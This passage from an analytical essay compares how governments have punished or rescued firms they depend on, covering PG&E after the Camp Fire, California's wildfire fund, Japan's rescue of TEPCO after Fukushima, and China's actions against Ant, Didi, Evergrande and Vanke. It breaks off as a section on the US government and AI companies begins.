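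Internal records would be the best evidence, as the Treasury emails were in HSBC's case. They might show whether the prosecutors handling Boeing's case recommended a trial, and whether the Pentagon or the Commerce Department warned against a conviction. The prosecutors' explanation would be more believable if they wrote before the negotiations that the chance of acquittal was high. It would also help to know how the department has treated companies since January 2025 that broke similar agreements but sold nothing the government needed. If it dropped its demands for guilty pleas from them too, a general change of policy would explain Boeing's treatment better than the government's dependence on the company would.

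Neither explanation accounts well for why no senior managers were charged. The 2025 agreement does not protect individuals, and prosecuting executives who had already left would not have stopped production. In 2021 the Justice Department concluded that senior management had not facilitated the deception of the FAA. Forkner is the only person it has put on trial over the MAX.

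## Electric utilities kept in business after catastrophes

A city needs electricity every day, whereas airlines could fly older aircraft while the FAA grounded the 737 MAX. Usually only one company has wires to a given house, so customers can't switch to a rival after it causes a disaster. Someone also has to keep its power lines or reactors safe immediately afterward. The people it harmed are often its customers, and may end up paying for their own compensation through their bills.

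Regulators can bar a utility from passing a fine on to customers, so that its shareholders pay. But a utility constantly borrows to build and repair its network. If a penalty makes lenders nervous, they charge more interest, and regulators normally let the utility recover that cost from customers.

After major disasters in California and Japan, the shareholders of electric utilities lost most of their money but kept part of the company. Hart and Moore's theory would instead predict that they fare as badly as the shareholders of nationalized banks, since a utility's shareholders are easy to replace.

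### PG&E's guilty plea and bankruptcy

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) serves about 16 million people in northern and central California. On 8 November 2018 a worn hook, nearly a century old, broke on one of its transmission towers, and the loose line started the Camp Fire. The fire killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E was already on federal probation over a 2010 gas explosion that killed eight people.

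In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. Prosecutors were not sure they could hold it responsible for an 85th death. The fine was the largest the law allowed, about $3.5 million, or roughly $41,000 per count. Prosecutors charged no individuals. Unlike Boeing, PG&E was convicted, but the conviction made little practical difference because its customers could not switch to another utility.

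The compensation claims were much more dangerous to PG&E. California courts can make a utility pay for a fire its equipment starts even if the utility was not negligent, and PG&E expected claims of more than $30 billion from the fires of 2017 and 2018. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, which froze the lawsuits while the company kept supplying power.

That November Governor Gavin Newsom threatened a state takeover if PG&E did not work out a plan to leave bankruptcy by 30 June 2020. In response, PG&E replaced most of its directors, agreed to pay no dividends for about three years and accepted a new six-step disciplinary process that could end with the loss of its licence. The legislature also passed a law allowing a non-profit company to take over PG&E if it failed again, but the state has never used that law. Regulators put PG&E on the first step of the disciplinary process in 2021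 for neglecting trees near its most dangerous lines, and removed it from the process the following year.

### How fire victims became shareholders

PG&E first proposed to pay the victims no more than $8.4 billion. It raised its offer to $13.5 billion in December 2019, after a group of bondholders promised the victims more under a rival plan that would have given the bondholders control of the company. The victims got a higher offer because two groups of investors wanted to own PG&E and each needed the victims' support.

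PG&E paid half the settlement in cash and half in its own shares, according to ABI. The shares went to the Fire Victim Trust, which the bankruptcy plan created to assess and pay claims. Lieff Cabraser's *2015, 2017, 2018 Northern California Fire Victims Trust Now Fully Funded* (2020) records that the trust began on 1 July 2020 with about 477 million shares and a first cash instalment of roughly $5.4 billion. The trust held about 22 percent of PG&E on behalf of people whose homes had burned down in fires the company caused.

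The settlement valued these shares at $6.75 billion, or about $14 each, but they were trading at around $9. The trust sold them gradually. If it had sold them all at once, it would have raised about $4.3 billion and could have paid at most 56 percent of the compensation it eventually awarded. The first 100 million shares brought in about $1.2 billion in early 2022, according to Insurance Journal. The share price then recovered, and when the trust sold its last shares in December 2023, its assets totaled just over $14 billion.

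Waiting produced more money for victims, but many needed it sooner to rebuild. By the end of April 2022, almost two years after PG&E left bankruptcy, the Fire Victim Trust had paid out about $3.5 billion, or 18 percent of the final awards. The trust reports that the awards came to $19.57 billion and that a last payment in October 2026 brought the share paid to 71.25 percent, so a family awarded $400,000 received $285,000 in total.

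| Group | What it was owed or owned | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Fire victims | $19.57 billion in awards | 71.25 percent, over six years |
| Insurers that had paid fire claims | About $20 billion | $11 billion in cash |
| Holders of the utility's bonds | About $17.5 billion | Full principal, though some had to accept lower interest |
| Old shareholders | The whole company, at about $48 a share before the Camp Fire | About a quarter of the company, at about $9 a share |
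| Customers | No claim, but a need for power | Uninterrupted ownership of the grid by one company, and much higher bills |

PG&E's bonds had no collateral, so bondholders ranked equally with the fire victims, yet the bondholders got all their principal back. Shareholders ranked behind both groups, but they could keep something because the bankruptcy plan treated $13.5 billion as full payment to the victims. A large majority of the victims voted for the plan before anyone had added up their individual losses. Rejecting it would have been risky because PG&E had to leave bankruptcy by the June deadline to join a new state fund for fire damage.

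Paying victims in shares also made it harder to punish the company. If regulators had fined PG&E $1 billion at its shareholders' expense, the trust's 22 percent stake would have lost about $220 million, more than 1 percent of the victims' awards. This conflict between punishing PG&E and compensating its victims lasted until the trust had sold its shares. In May 2020 California's utility regulator imposed penalties of about $2.1 billion for the fires, mostly by barring PG&E from charging customers for certain costs. The penalties included a $200 million fine payable to the state, but the regulator permanently suspended it because of the bankruptcy and the competing needs of the victims.

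PG&E's customers kept their electricity supply, but residential prices rose by more than half between early 2021 and early 2024. Much of the increase paid for burying lines, trimming trees and other fire prevention, which customers would also have had to fund if PG&E had been publicly owned.

### California's wildfire fund

In July 2019, California's legislature created the state fund that PG&E wanted to join, to cover claims from future fires caused by utilities. Half of the planned $21 billion was to come from the shareholders of the three big private utilities and half from their customers, through a charge of about $2.50 a month. The fund pays claims once a utility's fires have caused about $1 billion of damage in a year, so victims no longer depend on one company's solvency.

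If a fire leads to $15 billion of claims against a utility and its insurance covers the first $1 billion, California's wildfire fund pays the other $14 billion. If the utility acted prudently, it repays nothing. If it did not, its shareholders must repay the fund, but only up to a cap linked to their investment in the grid. For Southern California Edison, which serves much of the area around Los Angeles, the cap is about $4 billion, so the fund would still bear about $10 billion. The cap does not apply if the utility consciously disregarded safety. Halvorsen (2026), in *California's Wildfire Fund Faces Depletion*, notes that a utility with a valid safety certificate is presumed to have acted prudently unless there is serious doubt about its conduct.

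The fund's first major test is the Eaton fire, which killed 19 people near Los Angeles in January 2025. Edison's chief executive, Pedro Pizarro, told investors that no viable explanation had appeared other than the company's equipment, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Says Its Equipment Likely Associated With 2025 LA Fire* (2026). By July 2026 Edison had offered victims more than $750 million through its own compensation programme (Claims Journal's *California Utility Says It's Offered $750M in Program for Eaton Fire Victims* (2026)). Total claims will probably be many times larger and drain the fund sooner than its designers planned. A 2025 law added $18 billion for later fires only, again split between shareholders and customers.

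In August 2026 Newsom proposed reducing what private utilities must pay for fires they cause. Critics objected that this would move costs from shareholders to customers and survivors. The legislature had not passed a reform by the end of October, when Edison's chief executive, Pizarro, warned that delay into 2027 would be costly (DiGangi, 2026, *Lack of wildfire reform is having 'dire and escalating impacts'*). *Edison CEO Warns Wildfire Impasse Risks Higher Customer Bills* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Edison's customers could pay hundreds of millions of dollars more if its credit rating falls to junk. Pizarro has an obvious stake in this argument, but customers do usually pay the interest on a utility's debt. A state could let regulators charge part of the extra interest to shareholders, but new investors would then ask for a higher return.

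### Why Japan rescued TEPCO

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), Japan's largest utility. About 160,000 people fled (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*). Japanese law makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable without limit for damage from an accident, even if it was not at fault, unless an extraordinary natural disaster caused the damage. TEPCO at first tried to invoke this exception, then apparently gave up, possibly because it expected public money if it accepted liability.

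The victims were in a weak legal position because holders of Japanese power companies' bonds are paid before ordinary creditors, while accident victims rank equally with banks that made unsecured loans (Morita 2012, *Rescuing Victims and Rescuing TEPCO*). TEPCO had assets of 14.8 trillion yen, pension debts of 0.4 trillion, bonds of 4.4 trillion and other debts of 8.3 trillion. If it had gone bankrupt and its assets had sold for their book value, 10 trillion yen would have remained after pensions and bonds. If the victims had been owed 10 trillion, total ordinary claims would have been 18.3 trillion, and each creditor, including the victims, would have received about 55 percent of what they were owed.

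The state could have made up the victims' losses directly, or given TEPCO enough to pay everyone.

| Trillion yen | Bankruptcy, with aid to the victims | Aid to TEPCO |
|---|---|---|
| Victims receive | 10 | 10 |
| Bondholders receive | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Banks and other ordinary creditors receive | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| Public aid needed | 4.5 | 8.3 |

Morita therefore argues that Japan should have let TEPCO go bankrupt and helped the victims directly. Aid to the company costs more because it also rescues the banks. The arithmetic is simplified, since buyers might have paid less than book value for a company with three ruined reactors, or more for its older power plants. The state also lent most of the money rather than giving it away. But the basic point is sound, because helping the victims required public money but not necessarily TEPCO's survival.

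Ministers considered making the banks share the loss. On 13 May 2011 Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesman, suggested that the public would not accept aid to TEPCO unless banks forgave some of their loans, and bank shares fell sharply (Energy Daily's *Japan moves to secure 'too big to fail' TEPCO* (2011)). The banks never had to forgive any. TEPCO had more bonds outstanding than any other Japanese company, and officials feared that a default would disrupt the whole market, a concern that GEPR's *What to Do about Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO)* (2012) also describes. Morita puts more weight on politics, particularly the influence of the banks, TEPCO's employees and the governing party. Fear of market disruption could justify protecting bondholders, whose claims ranked first anyway, but it is a weaker reason for protecting banks and shareholders.

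Japan had recently wiped out a major company's shareholders without shutting the company down. Its largest airline, JAL, entered bankruptcy in January 2010 and kept flying with state support, while banks forgave about 520 billion yen of its debt. Unlike TEPCO, JAL did not owe money to disaster victims or have to keep damaged reactors cool.

### How TEPCO's victims get paid

Parliament passed the rescue law on 3 August 2011, as Clifford Chance (2011) explained at the time. It set up a state-backed fund that gives TEPCO money for compensation. TEPCO passes it on to the victims, and the fund recovers it over decades from three main sources:

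- a yearly charge on all Japanese companies with nuclear plants;
- an extra charge on TEPCO, which depends on its profits;
- gains from the eventual sale of the state's shares in TEPCO.

Nuclear operators together pay a yearly charge of 194.6 billion yen, of which TEPCO pays 67.5 billion. Other companies, and to a large extent their customers, pay almost two-thirds of the charge for the Fukushima accident, which they did not cause. The law describes the charge as mutual insurance, but this is less convincing because the companies began paying only after the accident.

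In July 2012 the fund put 1 trillion yen into TEPCO in return for preferred shares with just over half the votes. The government brought in a lawyer, Kazuhiko Shimokobe, as chairman, and a TEPCO manager, Naomi Hirose, became president. Household electricity prices rose by about 8 percent that September. The old shareholders kept their shares, which had already lost about 85 percent of their value, according to Electricity Forum's *Anti-nuclear mood melts Tepco’s hopes of normality*. They have received no dividends since the accident. A share worth 2,000 yen in early 2011 averaged about 615 yen in the year to March 2026.

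The expected cost is still growing. Japan's Board of Audit reported in November 2026 that TEPCO had paid 11.7 trillion yen in compensation and expected to pay 13.8 trillion in all, up from an estimate of 12.3 trillion in 2021. These figures include cleaning up contaminated land. 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026), which summarizes the audit, gives the cost of dismantling the plant as at least another 5.8 trillion. In 2023 the government estimated 8 trillion for dismantling and 23.4 trillion in total.

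The auditors also calculated that the state would recover its compensation money in 2050 if TEPCO meets its targets and the state can sell its shares at 1,500 yen each. If TEPCO's extra charge stays at its latest level and the shares stay at 615 yen, recovery would take until 2065. These dates leave out interest, which would cost taxpayers about 100 billion yen a year at March 2026 rates.

On these figures, the state's preferred shares could convert into about 3.3 billion ordinary shares, compared with the 1.6 billion that other investors hold, leaving those investors with about a third of TEPCO. Each 100-yen rise in the share price would add 330 billion yen to the value of the state's shares, so the state now has the same interest in the company's success as PG&E's fire victims had. It also faces a conflict, because a higher yearly charge on TEPCO repays the public sooner but reduces the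 profits that support the share price.

### The case against TEPCO's former executives

TEPCO's shareholders sued its former executives on the company's behalf, arguing that they had ignored warnings of a large tsunami. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO 13.32 trillion yen, or $97 billion (Fortune, 2022). The executives could never have raised more than a tiny fraction of this, so the main effect would have been to establish that they were to blame and to take what they owned.

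The Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025. It held that the executives could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size, despite an official earthquake assessment in 2002 (JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025)). The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, according to TerraDaily. The Supreme Court had already finalized the acquittal of two former executives in March 2025, ending the only criminal trial over the accident.

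Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state was not liable to victims of the Fukushima nuclear accident, and lower courts have followed. TEPCO is therefore the only party that legally owes them compensation, although the state provides the money. In September 2026 an Osaka court ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to some of 221 evacuees, who had sought 2.9 billion yen from the company and the state together (张 (2026), in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*).

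### Restarting Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

TEPCO is supposed to provide about 500 billion yen a year for compensation and dismantling. According to its *Application for the Amendment of the Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026), each reactor it restarts would improve its annual financial result by about 100 billion yen. Compensation for the Fukushima nuclear accident therefore depends partly on TEPCO running reactors again.

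Its only hope of doing so soon is Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, which stood idle for years after Fukushima. Reactor No. 6 restarted in early 2026. TEPCO expected No. 7 to contribute from the 2029 financial year, but in November 2026 it announced that a required anti-terrorism facility would be late, delaying the reactor by more than a year (Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026)).

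The nuclear regulator had also barred TEPCO from operating the plant between 2021 and 2023 because of poor security, including broken intruder detectors. The ban is good evidence that an independent regulator can be strict with a company even when the state holds most of the votes and needs its profits. It was easier to impose because Tokyo could get electricity from other power stations, so the ban cost money but did not cut off anyone's supply.

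TEPCO's finances remain weak. It made an ordinary profit of 417 billion yen in the year to March 2026 but a net loss of 454 billion yen after recording 914 billion yen in disaster costs (TEPCO, *2025年度決算について*, 2026). It is looking for outside partners to invest in it, while the state fund plans to keep more than half the votes.

### Would removing the owners have been better?

Victims in both countries needed the company to survive, but for different reasons. PG&E's victims had a fixed settlement and bore the risk that its shares would fall, while TEPCO's victims have an open-ended claim, and the state has increased its support as compensation estimates have grown. The Japanese arrangement protects victims better against the company's collapse but exposes the public to much more risk. Victims have still faced long disputes over what TEPCO owes.

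This dependence came from how governments and courts arranged compensation. The state could have paid the victims in cash and taken over their claims against the company. It could then have waited for the company to pay, or wiped out the shareholders, without leaving the victims worse off. California's wildfire fund partly does this by paying victims before the shareholders' share is decided. But the fund can run out, and its cap protects shareholders however much damage their company causes.

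Some Californians wanted to replace PG&E's owners. In 2019 San Francisco offered PG&E $2.5 billion for its wires in the city, but the company refused. The mayor of San Jose led a campaign that year to turn PG&E into a customer-owned cooperative. A public or cooperative utility pays no dividends and can often borrow at lower interest rates. Suppose a grid worth $100 million gets half its money from shareholders who expect 10 percent a year and half from lenders who charge 5 percent. Its financing costs $7.5 million a year. A public owner that could borrow the whole sum at 4 percent would pay $4 million, saving customers $3.5 million a year.

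The saving from public ownership is smaller than it looks, because shareholders also absorb losses. PG&E's old shareholders lost about $20 billion between the Camp Fire and July 2020. If the public had owned the company, customers or taxpayers would have borne much of that. Publicly owned utilities cause fires too, as Los Angeles's did in 2019 when a branch hit one of its lines. If cities with few fires bought their own wires, the remaining customers in the forests and hills would have to share the cost of the most dangerous lines. These are better arguments against buying a utility at full price before a fire than against taking it over afterwards, when the shareholders have already absorbed what they can.

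The main argument against liquidating TEPCO in 2011 was that the accident was still going on. *Why wasn’t TEPCO bankrupted?*, by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC, accepts that liquidation might have hindered the emergency work, but objects that investors who had taken a risk for profit passed their losses to the public. It says these investors lost nothing, which is true of the banks but not of the shareholders. The emergency justified keeping TEPCO's engineers and contractors at the site but did not require keeping its shareholders, and the state's purchase in 2012 showed that control could change without interrupting the work. The company could have been put into bankruptcy a year or two later, but by then the rescue law had committed the state to TEPCO's survival.

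A nuclear company's owners would have too little reason to be careful even if they stood to lose the full value of their shares. Ramseyer, in *Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines*, argues that TEPCO took risks because limited liability meant it would never pay the full cost of a meltdown. Before the Fukushima accident, its shares were worth about 3.2 trillion yen, less than a quarter of the compensation it now expects to pay. The shares then fell to about 15 percent of that value, so wiping out the shareholders would have cost them only that remainder. Governments would have to rely mainly on safety rules, or make utilities buy far more insurance before an accident.

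## China's discipline of Ant Group, Didi and property developers

Shareholders of TEPCO and PG&E could defend what they still owned in independent courts. Chinese owners have much less protection, because China's courts answer to the Communist Party. The US Supreme Court made the government return the steel mills it had seized, but a Chinese court is unlikely to do the same for a firm there. China is therefore a test of how dependence on firms affects a government that the law hardly restrains.

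The government needed all the firms it punished from 2020 onwards. Ant Group's payment app, Alipay, handled 118 trillion yuan in the year to June 2020, and Ant had arranged about 2.1 trillion yuan of loans to consumers and small businesses. Didi ran most of the country's ride-hailing and held detailed records of where people travelled. Property developers employed millions of people, and families kept most of their savings in homes. Developers also bought land from local governments. *Volatility Spillovers in China's Real Estate Crisis* (Manso, 2026) puts land sales and special property taxes at 37.6 percent of local government revenue in 2020.

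### Ant Group

In autumn 2020 Ant was preparing what would have been the largest share sale in history, raising more than $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong at a valuation of about $315 billion. On 24 October Jack Ma, who controlled Ant and had co-founded the online retailer Alibaba, told an audience that included senior officials that Chinese banks behaved like pawnshops. He also compared the international banking rules to a club for old people. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the next day the Shanghai exchange halted the sale, two days before trading was due to begin.

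Regulators had a genuine concern about Ant's lending. Banks and other investors supplied about 98 percent of the money, so Ant earned fees on the loans while others bore most of the losses. On the day they summoned Ma, regulators proposed that online lenders put up at least 30 percent of any loan they made jointly with a bank. If 5 of every 100 yuan lent were lost, Ant's share of the loss would rise from 0.1 yuan to 1.5 yuan. Officials almost certainly began drafting these rules before Ma's speech, which he had given only nine days earlier. But the securities regulator had given the share sale its final approval just three days before the speech, so the speech probably explains why regulators acted when they did.

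Over the next two years Ant moved its consumer lending into a licensed company with more capital, and a firm owned by the city of Hangzhou bought 10 percent of that company. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, and his share of the votes fell from more than 50 percent to about 6 percent. The central bank and other regulators fined Ant 7.1 billion yuan that July. They also fined the payment business of its main rival, Tencent, about 3 billion yuan, which suggests Ma was not their only target.

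Ma lost control of Ant, but he did not have to hand over his shares. Ant said the new voting arrangements left every shareholder's economic interest unchanged. But in July 2023 it offered to buy back some shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, three-quarters less than in 2020.

Alipay kept working throughout. Ma had no executive job at Ant, so removing him caused little disruption. The models predict that a state will remove an owner in this situation.

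### Didi

Didi raised $4.4 billion in New York on 30 June 2021, although Chinese officials had reportedly urged it to wait. Two days later the internet regulator began a data-security investigation and barred Didi from registering new users. It then ordered app stores to remove the app. People who already had the app could still book rides, so the regulator punished the company without stranding its passengers. Competitors could take the customers Didi could not register.

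Didi's shareholders voted to leave the New York exchange in May 2022, and trading there ended in June. In July the regulator fined the company 8.03 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) for illegally collecting and handling personal data. The fine was about 4.6 percent of Didi's 2021 revenue, just under the 5 percent maximum in China's data-protection law. The regulator also fined the chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. Didi could register new users again from January 2023.

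As with Boeing, the official fine was a small part of what shareholders lost. Didi sold its shares at $14, and they were trading at about $2.30 when it delisted from New York. On the original valuation of roughly $68 billion, shareholders lost about $57 billion, more than 40 times the fine. Part of that loss reflects a general fall in Chinese technology shares. Cheng, Didi's founder, kept his job. The largest shareholders, Japan's SoftBank and the American company Uber, had no part in running Didi and little influence in Beijing.

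### The three red lines

In August 2020 the central bank and the housing ministry gave 12 large developers three limits on their debt, which became known as the three red lines. UBS's *China‘s three red lines* lists them:

- liabilities below 70 percent of assets, leaving out advance payments from home buyers;
- debt minus cash, called net debt, below 100 percent of equity;
- cash greater than the debt due within a year.

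A developer that stayed within all three lines could increase its debt by up to 15 percent a year. Each line it crossed lowered that limit by 5 percentage points, so a developer that crossed all three could not increase its debt at all.

Suppose a developer has assets of 1,000, including cash of 120, and liabilities of 850, so its equity is 150. The liabilities include 250 that buyers have paid for unfinished homes and 300 of debt, half of it due within a year. Subtracting the buyers' 250 from both liabilities and assets leaves 600 and 750, a ratio of 80 percent. Net debt is 180, or 120 percent of equity. Cash is 0.8 times the debt due within a year. The developer has crossed all three lines.

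A developer could sell land to repay debt, but land it values at 100 might fetch only 80 in a hurried sale. It could instead collect another 50 from buyers of homes it has not built, and keep the cash.

| | Limit | At the start | After selling land at a 20% discount | After taking 50 more from buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liabilities to assets | Below 70% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Net debt to equity | Below 100% | 120% | 77% | 87% |
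| Cash to debt due within a year | Above 1 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Lines crossed | | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Permitted growth in debt | | 0% | 10% | 10% |

Both methods bring the developer within two of the limits. Selling the land reduces its debt but results in a loss of 20. Taking more money from buyers only makes the developer look safer, because it now owes them another 50 worth of homes. The rules therefore gave developers a reason to rely more on buyers, who would suffer most if a developer failed.

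The ratings agency S&P estimated that only 6.3 percent of the developers it rated met the limits, according to UBS. Vanke, one of the largest and most cautious developers, narrowly failed to meet them, with ratios of 70.4 percent, 18.1 percent and 1.8 at the end of 2020, according to The Standard's *Vanke deleverages to meet three red lines*. A state newspaper quoted by Liu in the South China Morning Post reported that one in five of the biggest developers would be barred from borrowing more from banks.

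The Standard's *Heavily indebted China Evergrande lagging peers in borrowing rules compliance* reported that officials had given developers until mid-2023 to comply, but lenders and buyers did not wait that long. According to Manso, developers, banks and speculators expected the government to back down, as it had before. Instead, it extended the limits to all developers in January 2021 and also limited how much banks could lend on property. This is a rare case of a government carrying out a costly threat against an industry it depended on, at least for a while.

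### Evergrande and Vanke

Evergrande, once China's largest developer, had crossed all three lines. It defaulted in late 2021 with about $300 billion in liabilities. A Hong Kong court ordered its parent company into liquidation in January 2024, and a Guangzhou court accepted a liquidation case against its main business in mainland China in August 2026. A restructuring specialist quoted in the Associated Press article *China moves to wrap up saga of troubled property giant Evergrande* (2026) expects creditors to recover less than a tenth of what they are owed.

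The day before the Guangzhou court acted, another court had sentenced Evergrande's founder, Hui Ka Yan, to life in prison for fraud and other crimes and confiscated his property. Hui had received more than $7 billion in dividends over about a decade, according to The Straits Times' *China Evergrande founder sentenced to life in prison for 'heinous crime'* (2026). The Chinese state can take back such gains, which executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers kept. Confiscation may not help creditors, though, because the liquidators in Hong Kong are pursuing the same fortune. The court also fined Evergrande and its mainland business a total of 15.8 billion yuan. Any money paid toward these fines will come at the creditors' expense, because the shareholders had nothing left to lose.

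A state can punish a firm's leader harshly and still rescue the firm. In 2021 China executed Lai Xiaomin for bribery and other crimes. He had chaired Huarong, a state-owned company that managed bad debts. Later that year state-owned investors put 42 billion yuan into Huarong, and its bondholders avoided a default.

The government has treated Vanke much more gently than Evergrande. Vanke's largest shareholder is Shenzhen Metro, which the city of Shenzhen owns. Vanke lost a record 88.6 billion yuan in 2025 and owed 351 billion yuan in June 2026, about 72 percent of it in bank loans. China Economic Review's *PROPERTY REVIEW* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that in September regulators asked some banks to give Vanke more time and not to classify its overdue loans as non-performing. This leniency closely resembles the soft budget constraint in Dewatripont and Maskin's model.

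The support has limits. In July Shenzhen Metro lent Vanke 519 million yuan towards the cash payments on two bonds that Vanke had just extended. In December Vanke was trying to postpone repayment of a 1.2 billion yuan bond for the second time. Yicai's *China Vanke Seeks to Extend Onshore Bond for Second Time* (2026) reports that Vanke offered to pay 5 percent of the principal, or 60 million yuan, plus interest. Caixin reports that the bondholders were due to vote on 8 December and that Vanke had 52.45 billion yuan in cash at the end of September.

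State ownership is the obvious explanation for the difference, but timing also matters. Evergrande failed when the government was trying to reduce borrowing, while Vanke got into serious trouble after the government had begun to support the industry. Vanke had also entered the downturn with less debt, and no court has found that it committed fraud on anything like Evergrande's scale. Its managers still faced some consequences, as its chairman and chief executive gave up their posts in January 2025 and the head of Shenzhen Metro became chairman.

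Investors changed their minds about how much state ownership protected a developer. Manso measured how much of the unexpected swings in one developer's share price could be traced to shocks at others, using 97 companies and a moving window of 100 trading days. When news of Evergrande's cash shortage first came out, investors treated state-owned developers as slightly safer. They shifted towards private developers about a year into the crisis, then back towards state-owned ones after Country Garden, a private developer, issued a profit warning in August 2023. These results describe perceived risk and don't measure how much money anyone lost.

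### Finishing the homes

Chinese developers usually sold homes before building them, and some spent the buyers' money on other projects. When developers ran out of cash, construction stopped, but the buyers still had to pay their mortgages. By July 2022 buyers at at least 300 projects were refusing to pay, according to reports cited in Central Banking's *PBoC aims to raise $150 billion for property bailouts, reports say*.

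The government responded in August 2022 by having state policy banks offer 200 billion yuan in loans to finish overdue homes, at 2.8 percent interest for the first two years. Xinmin Weekly (2022) describes strict rules that reserved the money for those homes. If a private lender would have charged 10 percent, the low rate was worth 14.4 billion yuan a year on the full amount. The special loans later reached 400 billion yuan, and builders had delivered about a third of the unfinished homes by May 2023 (Sun, 2023, *A Third of China's Unfinished Presold Homes Are Delivered*).

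In January 2024 the government added a whitelist of projects that local officials nominate for bank loans. Builders delivered about 7.5 million delayed homes between August 2022 and December 2025, according to housing ministry figures in Ma Yifan's *Policy Action Eases China's Property Delivery Crisis* (2026). Central bank governor Pan Gongsheng put approved whitelist loans at more than 8.4 trillion yuan in November 2026. The cost to the public should be lower than that total, because developers should repay most of the loans. If 5 percent were never repaid, lenders, many of them state-owned, would lose 420 billion yuan.

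Lending to projects let the state protect home buyers without rescuing Evergrande's shareholders or most of its creditors. It was still much more expensive than disciplining Ant or Didi, because those platforms kept the engineers and software they needed when the state acted against their owners. New managers could not finish Evergrande's half-built flats without new money, since the company had already spent what was needed to complete them. A failed owner may therefore be easy to replace and still leave the state with huge losses to pay for, as PrivatBank's owners did in Ukraine.

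| Firm | Critical function | Founder or top managers | Shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Payments continued, lending under stricter rules | Ma lost control | Kept shares worth about a quarter of the 2020 valuation |
| Didi | Rides continued, with no new users for 18 months | Cheng stayed | Lost about 84 percent by the delisting |
| Evergrande | Many homes needed outside money to finish | Hui got life in prison | Lost practically everything |
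| Vanke | Building continued with state support | Replaced in the top posts | Kept their shares at a much lower price |

### What the crackdown cost

On 3 November 2020, when Ant's share sale stopped, Alibaba's shares fell by about 8 percent in New York, while the American market rose by almost 2 percent. If Alibaba would otherwise have moved with the market, the news cost its shareholders about 10 percent of the company's value, or more than $80 billion. Alibaba's stake of about a third of Ant was worth about $105 billion at the planned valuation. The estimate of the shareholders' loss is fairly reliable because it covers a single day dominated by one piece of news. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion over the following two years, but rising American interest rates, Covid lockdowns and the threat of delisting in New York also contributed.

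Official investment figures suggest that property accounted for most of the economic damage. Private investment fell by 0.4 percent in 2023, but excluding property development it rose by 9.2 percent. Some of that growth came from manufacturers the state was encouraging, so it does not show that technology founders had regained their confidence. Property investment fell from 14.8 trillion yuan in 2021 to about 10 trillion in 2024. In the first eight months of 2026 it fell another 19.9 percent from a year earlier, according to China Economic Review.

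In 2020 the economists Kenneth Rogoff and Yuanchen Yang used data on what industries buy from one another to estimate that a housing slump could easily reduce China's output by 5 to 10 percent over several years. They also thought China had built too much housing and that a correction was inevitable, so the red lines may have caused only part of the loss.

*L2-relaxation for Economic Prediction* (2025) describes a way to separate Chinese causes from global ones. It uses price changes in 64 other countries before August 2020 to predict what Chinese factories would have charged from June 2021 onwards, and compares the prediction with actual prices. The method should remove the effect of global swings in oil or metal prices. But its estimate of the effect of property policy would also include the effects of China's Covid lockdowns, many of which fell in the same period.

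Households lost wealth too. The Associated Press reports that home prices have fallen by roughly 20 percent or more since 2021. With a 20 percent fall, a family that had a flat worth 2 million yuan and a mortgage of 1 million would have lost 40 percent of its home equity.

### Why the government eased

China's leaders began promising support for internet platforms in spring 2022, and in January 2023 a senior regulator said the clean-up of the platforms' financial businesses was basically complete. Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs, including Ma, in February 2025. A law to promote the private economy took effect that May, with provisions for treating private firms equally and protecting them from arbitrary fines and seizures.

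Property policy changed more completely. At least three developers stopped reporting their red-line figures around 2023, according to The Edge Singapore. In January 2026, a media outlet run by the housing ministry reported that the policy had basically ended. That June, Trivium China's *Regulators relax oversight of banks’ property-related lending* (2026) reported that regulators had also begun relaxing their oversight of banks' property lending.

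Some analysts think the campaign had achieved its aim. Liu Shui of China Index Holdings, a property research firm, argued that developers had stopped borrowing to expand and that the most aggressive ones had already defaulted. Citi's analysts thought the end of the red lines might signal that the industry had finished reducing its debt and capacity, according to Jim in *China reportedly drops rules that sparked property crisis, developer shares surge*.

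This explanation is fairly convincing for the platforms. When the government eased its pressure on them, it stopped adding restrictions but kept the lending and data rules in force, and Ma did not regain control of Ant.

This explanation is much less convincing for property. The government began lending to unfinished projects within weeks of the mortgage boycott, while many developers were still in default. Regulators still needed to ask banks to overlook Vanke's missed payments in September 2026, which suggests the industry had not become safe. The government's dependence on housing probably forced the change in policy. But the change protected the industry more than its owners, since Hui received his life sentence while property investment was still falling. His case is only modest evidence of that, because Evergrande no longer needed him by then.

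The government is also trying to depend less on developers. Under rules issued in August 2026, banks can release the mortgage on a presold home only after the project is complete, according to another China Economic Review article. If a developer fails, its lenders should then bear the loss, and fewer families should be left paying for homes that do not exist.

The private-economy law is a weaker safeguard for owners because no independent court can hold the government to its promises. Investors have little reason to trust that a government that can halt a record share sale in a day will not do so again. Its freedom to discipline owners may therefore make new owners harder to attract.

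## How the US government has treated the AI companies it relies on

Unlike Jack Ma, the heads of American AI companies can sue the government, and one did in 2026. The government depends on several of these companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train AI systems, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell models that soldiers and civil servants use. None of the four has failed, so the evidence on rescues is mainly promises. The evidence on discipline comes mostly from two disputes in 2026, one over Nvidia's chief executive and one over Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon.

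### OpenAI's "backstop"

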